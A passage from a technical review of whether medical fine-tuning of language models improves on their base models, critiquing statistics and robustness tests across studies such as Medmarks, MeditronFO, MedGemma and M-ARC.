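Jeong and colleagues tested how much the method of comparison matters by repeating the analysis with a prompt chosen to suit only the medical model and counting every difference in accuracy as a win or a loss. The table gives the share of comparisons that the medical models won when the prompts contained no worked examples.

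| Tests | Separate prompts and a significance test (%) | Medical model's prompt and no test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 9.0 | 74.2 |
| Clinical notes | 28.0 | 60.0 |
| Medical images | 6.3 | 62.5 |

In the right-hand column, two equally good models would each win half of the comparisons if there were no ties, so a win rate of 60% is only a little better than chance.

The choice of prompt can change the result even when the significance test is the same. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B won none of its 11 comparisons with its base model on knowledge questions and lost four when each model used the prompt that suited it. When both used the prompt that suited Clinical-Camel, it won six and lost none. On one MMLU subject, the two models' preferred prompts had the same instruction and the same question. Apart from the choice of examples, they differed mainly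 in the punctuation around the words "question" and "answer".

The prompt search may have been slightly unfair to some medical models. When a developer recommended a prompt format, Jeong and colleagues used it and varied only the worked examples. This gave them ten combinations to search for that model, while they could search 110 for its base. The effect is probably small, because a recommended format should suit the model it was written for.

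A drawback of the significance test is that small test sets nearly always produce a tie. Jeong and colleagues also compared two medical vision-language models with their base models on eight sets of image questions, and 75% of the comparisons without examples were ties. Five of the eight sets have only 25 questions each. By the rule of thumb from the section on confidence intervals, the margin on a difference is then about ±20 points, so only a very large difference would have been detectable on these five sets.

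### After fine-tuning both models

A medical model might also be a better starting point for further training, even if it does no better than its base model before that training. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on each test's training questions, adjusting only a small set of added weights, and compared them again.

On the knowledge questions, the medical models now won 53.8% of comparisons and lost none, but their average gain was only 1.6 points. Models built on Llama 3 tended to win less often than those built on Llama 2. On the clinical notes, the medical models tied 90.7% of comparisons, won 6.7% and lost 2.7%. Earlier training on medical text therefore helped a little with knowledge questions and made almost no measurable difference for notes. Some of the ties may hide small effects, since EHRNoteQA, one of the note-based tests, had fewer than 200 questions left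 for testing.

A hospital with its own labelled notes could take this as a reason to fine-tune a general model directly. The study can't show whether that reasoning holds for newer models, which have different bases and very different training.

### Medmarks

Results on Medmarks, the suite of 30 benchmarks from May 2026, are more favourable. Warner and colleagues tested six recent medical models and left out older ones, which they considered severely outdated. They conclude that medical fine-tuning improves on the base models in almost every case.

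They summarise results as a win rate. On one benchmark,

win rate = (number of models beaten + half the number of ties) ÷ number of other models

The overall win rate is an average over benchmarks, weighted by the logarithm of the number of questions. MedQA, with about 1,270 questions, therefore counts roughly one and a half times as much as M-ARC, which has 100. A win rate depends on which other models are in the ranking, and a rise of 0.04 doesn't correspond to any fixed number of percentage points.

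The published rates are also hard to reconcile with the formula. A model near the bottom on most benchmarks should have a rate close to zero, but Gemma 3 4B, among the lowest in the ranking, has 0.321. The leader, Gemini 3 Pro, has only 0.663. Comparing the models question by question would be more likely to produce such a narrow range.

The table covers the 19 benchmarks whose answers a program can check. The last column gives the computing hours on H100 chips that each model needed for them, according to the paper's cost estimates.

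| Medical model | Base model | Win rate, base to medical | Computing hours, base to medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 to 0.378 | 2.8 to 24.7 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 to 0.376 | 2.8 to 16.6 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 to 0.502 | 6.3 to 40.3 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 to 0.552 | 17.4 to 69.2 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 to 0.552 | 5.7 to 47.1 |
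| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 to 0.598 | 403 to 241 |

Five of the six medical models have a higher rate than their base. The figures for AntAngelMed are uncertain because another table in the same paper gives 0.489 for it and 0.487 for its base, so its gain is either 0.035 or 0.002. Warner and colleagues give no confidence intervals for any of these differences.

The computing hours suggest that the gains come mostly from longer reasoning rather than medical knowledge. All five models that improved needed four to nine times as much computing as their bases, probably because they write more before answering. Baichuan-M3 did not improve, and it needed less computing than its base, which already reasons at length. Warner and colleagues raise this explanation for one pair, since Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model and its base is not. They also say they had no time to tune the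 set-up for each model, so the hours are only a rough guide to answer length.

Warner and colleagues also ran each model with its developer's recommended settings where these existed, so the MedGemma models ran at a temperature of 0 and the Gemma models at a temperature of 1. Some of MedGemma's advantage could come from its less random output.

Eight of the 30 benchmarks have public training sets, and four of these are among the 19 in the table: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedCalc-Bench. Another of the 19, MedHallu, uses questions derived from PubMedQA. Warner and colleagues report gains on most of the benchmarks, so training on these sets is unlikely to explain all of the gains. They could check this by recalculating the win rates without the benchmarks that have training sets, which would bring the comparison closer to an out-of-distribution test.

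### MeditronFO

Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, avoid the problem of undisclosed data by publishing their data and code. They fine-tuned six general models on the same 533,888 medical examples. They took questions from public collections, including the training parts of MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, and used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to generate more questions and write all the answers. They then searched their data for test questions and removed 4,197 examples. Most of these matched MedMCQA or PubMedQA test questions, which shows how easily public collections can bring test questions into training data.

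They kept MedXpertQA out of training as an out-of-distribution check. The table shows how many points each model's score changed from its base model's. The last row is Google's MedGemma, which has the same base model as one of the six. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit.

| Model | MedQA (ID) | MedXpertQA (OOD) | IFEval | HealthBench | HealthBench, adjusted for length |
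|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | +9.2 | +4.3 | −20.5 | +10.0 | +4.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | +6.5 | +5.5 | +2.6 | +15.0 | +9.1 |
| EuroLLM-22B | −0.6 | +0.3 | −5.5 | +3.5 | −3.3 |
| Apertus-8B | +8.6 | +3.3 | −31.4 | +16.1 | +6.1 |
| EuroLLM-9B | +2.4 | +3.1 | −17.6 | +15.3 | +8.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +1.3 | +1.5 | −20.0 | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B (from Gemma-3-27B) | +10.5 | +8.3 | −1.3 | −0.6 | +0.8 |

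Averaged over four exam-style tests (MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedXpertQA), three of the six medical models scored 3.3 to 5.3 points higher than their base models. The changes for the other three were within the margin of error. Using a more lenient program to read the answers reduces OLMo's average gain from 4.9 points to 1.7, because the strict program could not read 6.4% of the base model's answers. The lenient program raises EuroLLM-9B's result from no change to a gain of 1.7 points, and hardly changes the gains of the two Apertus models.

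Both Apertus models gained about half as much on MedXpertQA as on MedQA, or less. For each model, the two gains differ by about 5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly ±3 points by the earlier rule of thumb, so the difference is probably real. But both models started close to chance on MedXpertQA, at 12% to 13%. They may have lacked the knowledge these questions require, in which case training on easier exams could not have helped much.

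The largest losses are outside medicine, so a study that tested only exam questions would have missed them. Four of the six models lost 17.6 to 31.4 points on IFEval, which tests instruction following, far more than the margin of about ±4 points on a single score. The teacher's style of answering seems partly responsible, since using a different teacher for the Apertus models recovered about a third of the loss. Instruction following matters in clinical work, where a model may have to fill in a form or keep to one page.

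All six models improved on HealthBench, but partly because they wrote longer answers. The adjustment in the last column subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. It removes about half of the gain for most models and turns two gains into losses. The models improved most on completeness criteria, and communication quality got worse for four of the six. The grader was Gemma-4-31B instead of the usual GPT-4.1, so these HealthBench scores are not comparable with those from other sources.

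### Tasks further from exams

Google makes a stronger claim for MedGemma than Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues make for their models. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) presents improvements on several tests that it labels out-of-distribution, meaning that Google did not use the data at any stage of development. This standard is looser than requiring a different hospital or task. MedXpertQA meets it, for example, even though some of its questions come from the same licensing exams as MedQA's.

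In one of these tests, AgentClinic-MIMIC-IV, the model has to work towards a diagnosis through a simulated consultation instead of answering multiple-choice questions. The 200 cases come from hospital records. Google reports an improvement of 10.8% over the base model, presumably in percentage points. With 200 cases, the 95% interval would be about 4 to 18 points, so the gain is probably real. This is among the best evidence that training of this kind can help with tasks other than exams. For the smaller, multimodal MedGemma, the test is closer to the training data than the label "out-of-distribution" suggests, because that data included more than 231,000 chest X-rays with reports from the hospital that also supplied the MIMIC-IV records.

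Google also reports gains of 15.5% to 18.1% in classifying chest X-rays from two collections that it did not use for training. Both come from different institutions than the main training set, so this test does involve a change of hospital. Google scored only five findings in one collection and three in the other, whereas Berger and colleagues used 14 labels.

MedGemma's results on written answers depend on the test. In the evaluation by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, MedGemma-27B scored about the same as its base model on HealthBench as a whole but 3.7 points lower on the subset of hard conversations, a significant loss. The same researchers used AutoMOOVE, a set of 516 short cases that clinicians wrote to contain traps. Three language models compare two answers to each case and vote for the better one. MedGemma won about 65% of these comparisons with its base model, counting each tie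 as half a win.

The MeditronFO version of Gemma-3-27B did even better on AutoMOOVE, winning 71% of comparisons with its base model and 57% of those with MedGemma, although its exam scores had barely improved. It had an advantage, because its training data included 24,000 artificial cases modelled on those from the same platform. The judges are also an imperfect substitute for doctors. On cases where the clinicians had all agreed with one another, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found that the judges' agreement with them had a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

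Baichuan-M3 shows a similar contrast in Medmarks. It scored slightly below its base model on the 19 benchmarks with checkable answers but clearly above it on the open-ended ones, with a win rate of 0.568 against 0.516. Language models graded the open-ended answers too, without adjusting for length.

Ren and colleagues built MR-Bench from hospital data to test models on clinical decisions. They report that even advanced models score much lower on these tasks than on exams. This gap is not evidence that medical training failed to carry over, because it doesn't measure how much the training improved either score.

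### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ partly because they count different things as evidence. Jeong and colleagues left out the knowledge tests whose training questions a medical model had already seen. This excluded all three Med42 models from that part of the study and Clinical-Camel from MedQA. Most of what remained measured whether reading medical articles helps with exam questions, which is itself a change of format and source. MedGemma and the MeditronFO models had trained on questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, so their gains on those tests are in-distribution. (Google's list of training data even gives 1,000 PubMedQA examples, the size of the whole labelled set, although the text mentions only the training part.)

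Stricter statistics would not remove the disagreement, because MedGemma's gains in the MeditronFO evaluation are well outside the margin of error on MedQA, MedMCQA and MedXpertQA. Only PubMedQA would count as a tie. A prompt chosen separately for Gemma might narrow the gap, but it would have to raise Gemma's score by more than 8 points to erase the gain on MedXpertQA. MedXpertQA was not in MedGemma's training data, so some of the exam gain did carry over to another exam.

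A better training recipe probably explains much of the difference between MedGemma and the older models. The clearest evidence comes from Gemma-3-27B, which two groups trained on largely the same public question collections. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned it on written answers from gpt-oss-120b, and its average score on the four exam-style tests rose by 0.6 points. Google trained it on a larger teacher model's answers and the probabilities the teacher assigned to each token, then applied reinforcement learning, and the average rose by 7.3 points. The comparison can't separate the effects of the teacher, the reinforcement learning and the learning rate, which Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues set much lower for Gemma than for their other models.

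The evidence on newer base models is weaker. Medical training should help less when the general model already has more medical knowledge, and the lower win rates for models built on Llama 3 are consistent with this. But MedGemma improved a great deal on a base model that already scored 76.9% on MedQA. Settling the question would require applying an older recipe, such as continued training on PubMed articles, to a recent model and testing it in the same way.

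The measured effect of medical training depends at least as much on the choice of tests as on the training recipe. For MedGemma-27B compared with Gemma-3-27B, the effect ranges from a gain of 10.5 points on MedQA to a loss of 3.7 points on hard HealthBench conversations.

Someone choosing a model can also consider general models other than the medical model's base. In Medmarks, the general reasoning model Qwen3-8B has a win rate of 0.502 on the benchmarks with checkable answers, the same as MedGemma 27B, which has more than three times as many parameters.

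## Tests that alter exam questions

A doctor who recognises a chlamydia infection will do so whether the exam lists it as option A or option D. To test whether models are as consistent, researchers change one feature of exam questions while keeping the medical content, and check whether the model still answers correctly. The shift is smaller than a move to a new exam, and researchers know what changed, so a fall in accuracy is easier to explain.

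The table shows some ways to alter the earlier question about a 27-year-old man with pain on urinating, white cells in his urine and a negative culture. The correct answer is (A) *Chlamydia trachomatis*, and the other options are lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis.

| Alteration | What the model sees | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the options | Chlamydia moves from A to D | D |
| Add options | 26 diagnoses, labelled A to Z | The letter next to chlamydia |
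| Replace the correct option | Option A becomes "None of the other answers" | A |
| Ask for the wrong options | "Select the three incorrect options" | B, C and D |
| Turn it into true or false | "The most likely cause is chlamydia. True or false?" | True |
| Remove the options | Only the case and the question | "Chlamydia", in the model's own words |
| Remove the question | Only the four options | None that medical knowledge could supply |

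Shuffling the answer options does not change how hard a question is, so a model that loses accuracy must have been relying on something other than medical knowledge. Removing the correct option, or all the options, changes the task, which makes a drop in accuracy harder to interpret.

Some studies use only questions that the model first got right, which makes some drop in accuracy inevitable. A model that guessed correctly among four options has only a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly again after the options are shuffled. Researchers also can't tell from a drop how training affected the model unless they give the base model the same altered test.

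### Replacing the correct option

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report the best-known test of this kind in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this was now the right choice, and 68 questions passed. Six models then answered both versions of these questions, prompted to reason step by step.

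| Model | Original, correct of 68 | Altered, correct of 68 | Drop (points) | Printed 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 | 2.70 to 18.92 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 | 10.81 to 29.73 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 42 | 26.5 | 17.57 to 39.19 |
| Model 4 | 63 | 40 | 33.8 | 24.32 to 47.30 |
| Model 5 | 58 | 33 | 36.8 | 28.38 to 51.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 | 27.03 to 51.35 |

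Models 3 to 5 are Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but the paper's text and table differ on which model had which drop. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only reasoning models of the six, had the smallest drops. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, and that clinical use should stay under human oversight until models can handle novel situations.

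The printed intervals cannot come from these 68 questions. Bedi and colleagues describe them as bootstrap intervals from 1,000 resamples. Any resample of 68 questions gives a drop that is a multiple of 1/68, so the endpoints should be too, but all 12 are multiples of 1/74. DeepSeek-R1's interval, for example, runs from 2/74 to 14/74. The most likely explanation is that the intervals come from an earlier version of the test with 74 questions. They are also too high. The middle of o3-mini's interval is 20.3 points, while its drop is 16.2. The journal does not appear to have published a correction.

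The intervals cannot be recomputed exactly because the paper gives only totals, not the number of questions that each model got right in only one of the two versions. However, DeepSeek-R1 missed five of the original questions, so at most five can have changed from wrong to right. The 95% interval for its drop is 2.1 to 15.6 points if none did, and −2.5 to 20.2 points if all five did.

Bedi and colleagues describe even DeepSeek-R1's decline as statistically significant. Under the exact McNemar test, it is significant only if no answer changed from wrong to right (p = 0.03). One such change would raise the p-value to 0.07. The other five models' declines are too large to be due to chance, whatever the paired counts are.

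### Is the altered question simply harder?

One objection is that the alteration makes a question harder for anyone, because a test-taker has to reject all three of the other options instead of only recognising the best one. Someone who judges each wrong option correctly 95% of the time, independently of the rest, will reject all three only 86% of the time. This is close to DeepSeek-R1's 84%, so a fall of this size could occur without any reliance on memorised patterns.

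Questions that ask for the "most likely" cause have a further problem. Without chlamydia in the list, tuberculosis is the best remaining explanation for the man's symptoms, so a test-taker who picks it may just be following the instructions. The clinician's check should have removed the worst cases, and the loss of 32 questions out of 100 suggests that there were many, but the check relied on one person's judgement.

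Bedi and colleagues did not include a human comparison, which would have shown how much harder the altered questions are. Two groups of doctors could each answer half of the questions in the original form and half in the altered form, with the halves swapped between groups. If their accuracy also fell by 15 points, o3-mini's drop would be unremarkable. Another useful control would put "None of the other answers" in place of a wrong option. A model that tends to avoid this phrase regardless of the question would do well on that version and badly on the one where the phrase is correct.

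Extra difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models differ so much. DeepSeek-R1 lost six questions and Llama-3.3-70B lost 26. The study cannot establish that reasoning training caused this difference, because DeepSeek-R1 is also far larger than Llama and it did not test any model alongside its base model. The gap between o3-mini and the next model is only seven questions, which could be due to chance.

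### Questions written as traps

Another approach is to write new questions that resemble familiar ones but have a different answer. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-ARC, a set of 100 such questions. The questions exploit the Einstellung effect, a tendency to apply a habitual solution where it no longer fits.

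In one question, a patient who was born without a brain takes a blood thinner and is less alert than usual. In exam questions, the answer for a less alert patient on a blood thinner is usually a brain scan to look for bleeding. This patient cannot have a brain bleed, so the right choice is to gather more information. Another question includes a blood pressure reading from an invalid site. OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring the pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

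Unlike Bedi and colleagues, Kim and colleagues tested people as well as models. Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. Three older medical models scored close to zero, well below chance, because their replies strayed from the question. These near-zero scores are a poor measure of flexibility, since no one can judge a model's reasoning until it gives an answer.

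The gap with physicians closed within about a year. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, 9 points above the physicians. The scores of Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' score. With only five physicians, this is weak evidence that the models and physicians perform equally well. The results are compatible with Claude being anywhere from slightly worse than the physicians to almost 20 points better.

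The interval that Shidara and colleagues give for Claude, 73.8% to 76.3%, is much too narrow to generalise to other questions of this kind. It apparently reflects only the variation between 15 runs on the same 100 questions, and the choice of questions could add as much as 8.5 points of uncertainty in either direction. They also report that the strongest models did well on the 20 questions that most physicians missed. Choosing questions because physicians missed them guarantees a low human score, so that comparison favours the models. The questions have also been public, so some newer models may have trained on them.

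The stronger models' success may not extend to other traps. *MedEinst* (Chen, Huang and colleagues) uses 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The two cases in a pair look alike, but a change in the evidence makes a different diagnosis correct. Unlike in the usual design, a good model should therefore change its answer. Frontier models often diagnosed the ordinary case correctly but missed the altered one.

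M-ARC allows one rough comparison between a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model. R1 scored 52% and V3 scored 50%, so reasoning training seems to have made little difference to this early model. The later results compare reasoning models with other models from the same companies, which can differ in much more than reasoning training.

### Seven versions of each question

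*ReMedQA* combines several alterations. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, took questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, and wrote seven versions of each. One is the original. Four others move the correct option to D, remove the letters, use Roman numerals, or ask for the three wrong options. The sixth replaces the correct option with "None of the provided options", and the last removes all the options. They then computed two measures:

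- ReAcc, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven versions
- ReCon, the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, whether right or wrong

GPT-5-mini scored about 90% on most of the multiple-choice versions, but its ReAcc was only 58.0%. MedGemma-4B had a ReAcc of 3.3%. ReAcc can never exceed a model's score on the hardest version, which was 64.1% for GPT-5-mini and 5.9% for MedGemma-4B. For both models, the hardest version was apparently the one with the correct option replaced. That one alteration therefore accounts for most of GPT-5-mini's drop from about 90% to 58%, and its difficulty for people is unknown. Reporting ReAcc without that version would better show how much the harmless changes matter.

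Some large models scored above 50% when they could see the answer options but not the question. That is more than twice the score expected from guessing, so the options must contain a good deal of information about the correct answer. Familiarity with the public questions may also help.

Cocchieri and colleagues reported that smaller models did better without answer options than with them. This seems to contradict Nananukul and Kejriwal, who found a 31-point fall when they withheld the options. The studies treated the questions differently. Cocchieri and colleagues left out questions that depend on their options, such as those asking which of several statements is true. They also had a judge model match each free-text answer to one of the original options, which may credit an answer merely for being closer to the right option than to the others. People who checked 300 matches agreed with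 95.5% of them. A second model assessed the answers that matched no option, and an expert found 81% of its judgements fully correct.

Medical models were no more robust than general ones in this study. But the models ranged from 3.8 to 120 billion parameters, so a medical model's disadvantage may be due to its size.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* that shuffling the answer options, which leaves the medical content of a question unchanged, lowered MedGemma's accuracy by up to 27.4 points. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the model favour certain answer positions more strongly. A test that keeps the answers in their published positions could therefore overstate MedGemma's ability. Without results for Gemma, the general model on which MedGemma is based, it is unclear whether medical training caused the weakness.

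Accuracy falls even more in adaptive tests. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026), an automated tester chose each change to a MedQA question based on the model's earlier replies. Most initially correct answers became wrong. Because such a test searches for failures, its results show how badly a model can perform under pressure, but do not estimate how often it would fail in ordinary use.

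### An invented organ

Hardly any of these results compare a trained model with its base model, so they provide little evidence about whether gains from training transfer. Three other studies do. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tested models on the Glianorex, a fictional organ, so no model can have learned facts about it in training.

A physician wrote a short description of the organ, its hormones and its diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words and then wrote exam questions from it, 488 in all. The models also translated the questions into French. Test-takers answered without seeing the textbooks.

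Two physicians each scored 27% on a sample of 100 English questions, about what guessing would give. The models averaged 64%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% when it saw only the answer options. Its written reasoning often contained test-taking rules, for example that a highly specific answer is likely to be right when the others are generic. In other cases, the model made up facts about the organ or applied facts about real autoimmune diseases.

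Some of this success comes from ordinary inference. In one published example, a patient works night shifts, eats processed food and drinks alcohol. The correct option recommends a supplement, exercise, less alcohol, regular sleep and stress management, so a careful reader can find it without knowing what the Glianorex is. The physicians said they had resorted to guessing, and they might have done better with more effort. A test-taker can score highly on such questions without the specific knowledge they are supposed to test.

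Two of the models, Meerkat-7B and Internist.ai, are medical versions of Mistral-7B. Griot and colleagues report that medical fine-tuning helped in English but not in French, although their detailed scores for Internist.ai do not match this summary. The table shows average scores across the two sets of questions, weighted by size.

| Model | English (%) | Gain | French (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
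| Mistral-7B (base) | 56.7 | – | 53.2 | – |
| Meerkat-7B | 61.9 | +5.2 | 49.5 | −3.8 |
| Internist.ai 7B | 62.6 | +5.9 | 60.1 | +6.8 |

By the earlier rule of thumb, each gain has a margin of about ±4.4 points. Internist.ai's gain carried over to French, but Meerkat's did not. Meerkat's two gains differ by 9 points, more than chance would easily produce. Meerkat was trained only on multiple-choice questions, whereas Internist.ai was also trained on general text and medical textbooks. This more varied training may have helped Internist.ai's gain carry over to French, but two models are too few to establish this.

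In English, medical training raised scores by 5 to 6 points on questions about an organ that was in none of the models' training data, so the gain cannot come from knowing the answers. The models may have become better at spotting cues in exam questions, or at choosing an answer letter, since Griot and colleagues scored each model by the probability it assigned to the options. Meerkat's developers reported a gain of 18.6% over Mistral-7B on real medical benchmarks. If that figure is in percentage points and the two kinds of test are comparable, more than a quarter of the gain could have come from these exam skills.

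### Reasoning models and their bases

In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested general reasoning models rather than medical ones. They paired three of these with the models they were built from. One pair was QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. The other two pairs, with 70 and 8 billion parameters, each consisted of an ordinary Llama model and a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

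On the original questions, QwQ scored 15.5 points higher than Qwen on part of MedQA, 19.5 points higher on MedBullets and 5.0 points higher on clinical cases from the journal *JAMA*. The smaller Llama reasoning model gained nothing on MedQA or MedBullets. The larger Llama reasoning model's gains are uncertain, because the paper reports the same number of correct answers for it as for o1-mini on three of the four exams, which looks like a copying error.

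To see whether correct answers survived, Wen and colleagues took 100 questions that all five of their large models had answered correctly, and another 100 that the three small models had also got right. They altered these in three ways, each with a milder and a harsher form:

- shuffling the options, or expanding them to 26
- turning the question into true or false, with or without the other options in view
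- replacing the correct option with "None of the above", or omitting that option and telling the model to say so if nothing fits

Shuffling had little effect on the large models, and reasoning models were generally more consistent than their base models. For the small models, reasoning training did not change the effect of shuffling. But it made them less consistent on the harsher versions of the true-or-false test, which removed the other options, and the none-of-the-above test, which removed the explicit "none" choice. When there was only an instruction to say if nothing fit, most models were consistent on fewer than 40% of the questions.

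Wen and colleagues attribute the small models' trouble with shuffling to memorised answers, but a weak preference between two options or a habit of choosing certain letters could have the same effect. They expect that people would do well on most of the altered questions, but did not test any. Because every model started at 100% on the selected questions, the study measures how stable correct answers are, but not how much of QwQ's 15.5-point gain would remain on altered questions. Measuring that would require giving both models the altered form of the whole exam.

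### From multiple choice to free text

The most direct evidence on medical training comes from tests that change the answer format. In *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same questions, AlphaMed's training set from MedQA and MedMCQA, and a larger Qwen model supplied the reasoning for SFT. The researchers tested the models on MedQA, MedMCQA, MedXpertQA and MMLU-Pro Health, using the questions in their usual form and as free-text questions graded by a language model. Detailed scores are in the paper's first version, *Single Answer Is Not Enough*.

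The first version also covers several released medical models. The table gives average gains over the base model, using each model's higher score from two prompts, direct and step by step. The model trained with reinforcement learning has results for only one prompt.

| Trained model | Base model | Gain, multiple choice | Gain, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +10.3 | +4.7 |
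| Reinforcement learning on multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +8.1 | +3.0 |
| m1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +8.0 | −4.4 |
| AlphaMed-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +9.3 | −18.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −13.5 | −39.5 |
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | +6.7 | +3.0 |

In the controlled experiment, a little under half of the multiple-choice gain carried over to free text, and SFT did at least as well as reinforcement learning. With the direct prompt, the untrained Qwen model scored 13.4% on multiple choice, which is worse than guessing. Measured against that score, both gains would look like 26 points, mostly because the answers became more readable.

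AlphaMed's gains carried over well from one multiple-choice exam to another, but on free-text questions it did much worse than the model it was trained from. Reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions does not always cause such a drop, since the controlled model was trained on the same questions and improved. Some detail of AlphaMed's training, such as its prompt or reward, may be responsible. HuatuoGPT-o1 often did not follow the requested format, so its scores mostly reflect answers that the grading program could not read. The lower scores therefore do not prove that either model lost medical knowledge.

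MedGemma 4B outperformed its base model both with answer options and in free text, but its lead was smaller in free text. The smaller lead is consistent with Nananukul and Kejriwal's suggestion that medical training makes models rely more on the options.

Training on other formats sometimes sharply reduced accuracy. Before training, the Qwen model scored 43.2% on free-text questions. After supervised fine-tuning on ranked lists of possible answers, it scored 1.2% on them because it kept writing lists. After reinforcement learning on free-text answers, it scored only 25.2% on free-text questions, and when asked for ranked lists, it included the correct answer for only 3.6% of questions.

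The two versions of the paper draw opposite conclusions from experiments of this kind. The first version concludes that models trained with reinforcement learning are more robust across formats. The revised version, from January 2026, concludes that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives more consistent results and that reinforcement learning is often more brittle, depending on the reward. The first version's scores fit the revised conclusion better. Two of its three SFT models held up in every format, while four of the five models trained with reinforcement learning scored far below the untrained model on free-text questions.

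## Why a gain may stay within the training distribution

When Taveekitworachai and colleagues replaced multiple-choice questions with free-text ones, their trained models kept less than half of their gains. Researchers have proposed several reasons why the rest might not carry over. More than one can apply to the same model, but each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction | Tests on medical models | Tests elsewhere |
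|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Reinforcement learning fails where the model never finds the right answer | Billing codes, exam questions | Few |
| Shortcuts | The gain disappears when a cue stops being useful | Exam questions, chest X-rays | Mathematics |
| Sharpening | Accuracy rises, but many attempts solve no more questions than before | Billing codes, medical images | Mathematics, code |
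| Forgetting | The further training moves a model, the more other abilities it loses | The losses, but not the distance | Mathematics, science, robotics |
| Narrow training data | More varied training carries over better | Only indirect ones | Card games, navigation, mathematics |

### Missing knowledge

RLVR scores a model's own attempts and gives it no medical text to learn from. If the model hasn't already learned that chlamydia doesn't grow on a routine culture, it can learn this only indirectly, when it happens to give the right answer and training makes that answer more probable.

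When a model guesses, the chance that GRPO has a correct attempt to reinforce depends on the number of possible answers. With four options, at least one of eight guesses is right 90% of the time. With 700 possible answers, the figure is about 1%, so nearly every group of attempts has zero advantages. Training should do nothing on a task where the model never succeeds. On multiple-choice exams, where guesses often succeed, a model could learn the answers to its training questions by trial and error without learning much that helps elsewhere.

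DRG-Sapphire, a model that assigns hospital billing codes, provides the clearest medical test. US hospitals give each stay a code called a diagnosis-related group (DRG), which largely determines what they are paid. The code depends on the main diagnosis or procedure and on any complications or other illnesses. The model reads a summary of the stay and has to write the official name of the correct code, out of more than 700.

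When Wang and colleagues applied GRPO directly to Qwen2.5 models, the models soon adopted the required output format but failed to produce correct codes. After SFT, the same reinforcement learning worked. The researchers then varied how many of their 236,192 training cases went to SFT and how many to GRPO. With 2,362 cases for SFT, ordinary GRPO reached an accuracy of 38.5%. With about 118,000 it reached 52.8%, a gain of roughly 2.5 points per doubling of the SFT data. With about 213,000 it reached 54.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge before reinforcement learning sets the limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

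The model with 90% of the cases in SFT scored only 10.5% before GRPO because it often broke the output format, so its apparent gain of 43.6 points from GRPO is misleading. The checkpoints with 75% and 95% of the cases in SFT scored about 47% before GRPO, which suggests that the real gain was around 7 points.

What kind of knowledge the models lacked is less clear. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself wrote the reasoning used for SFT after seeing the correct code, and a domain expert found frequent factual errors in it. SFT reliably supplied the list of official code names and many examples of stays that received them. Because answers had to match the official name, an untrained model could understand a case and still score zero. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, but it doesn't show that the untrained models lacked medical facts. It also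 doesn't measure transfer, since the training and test cases come from the same collection of hospital records.

### Recall questions and reasoning questions

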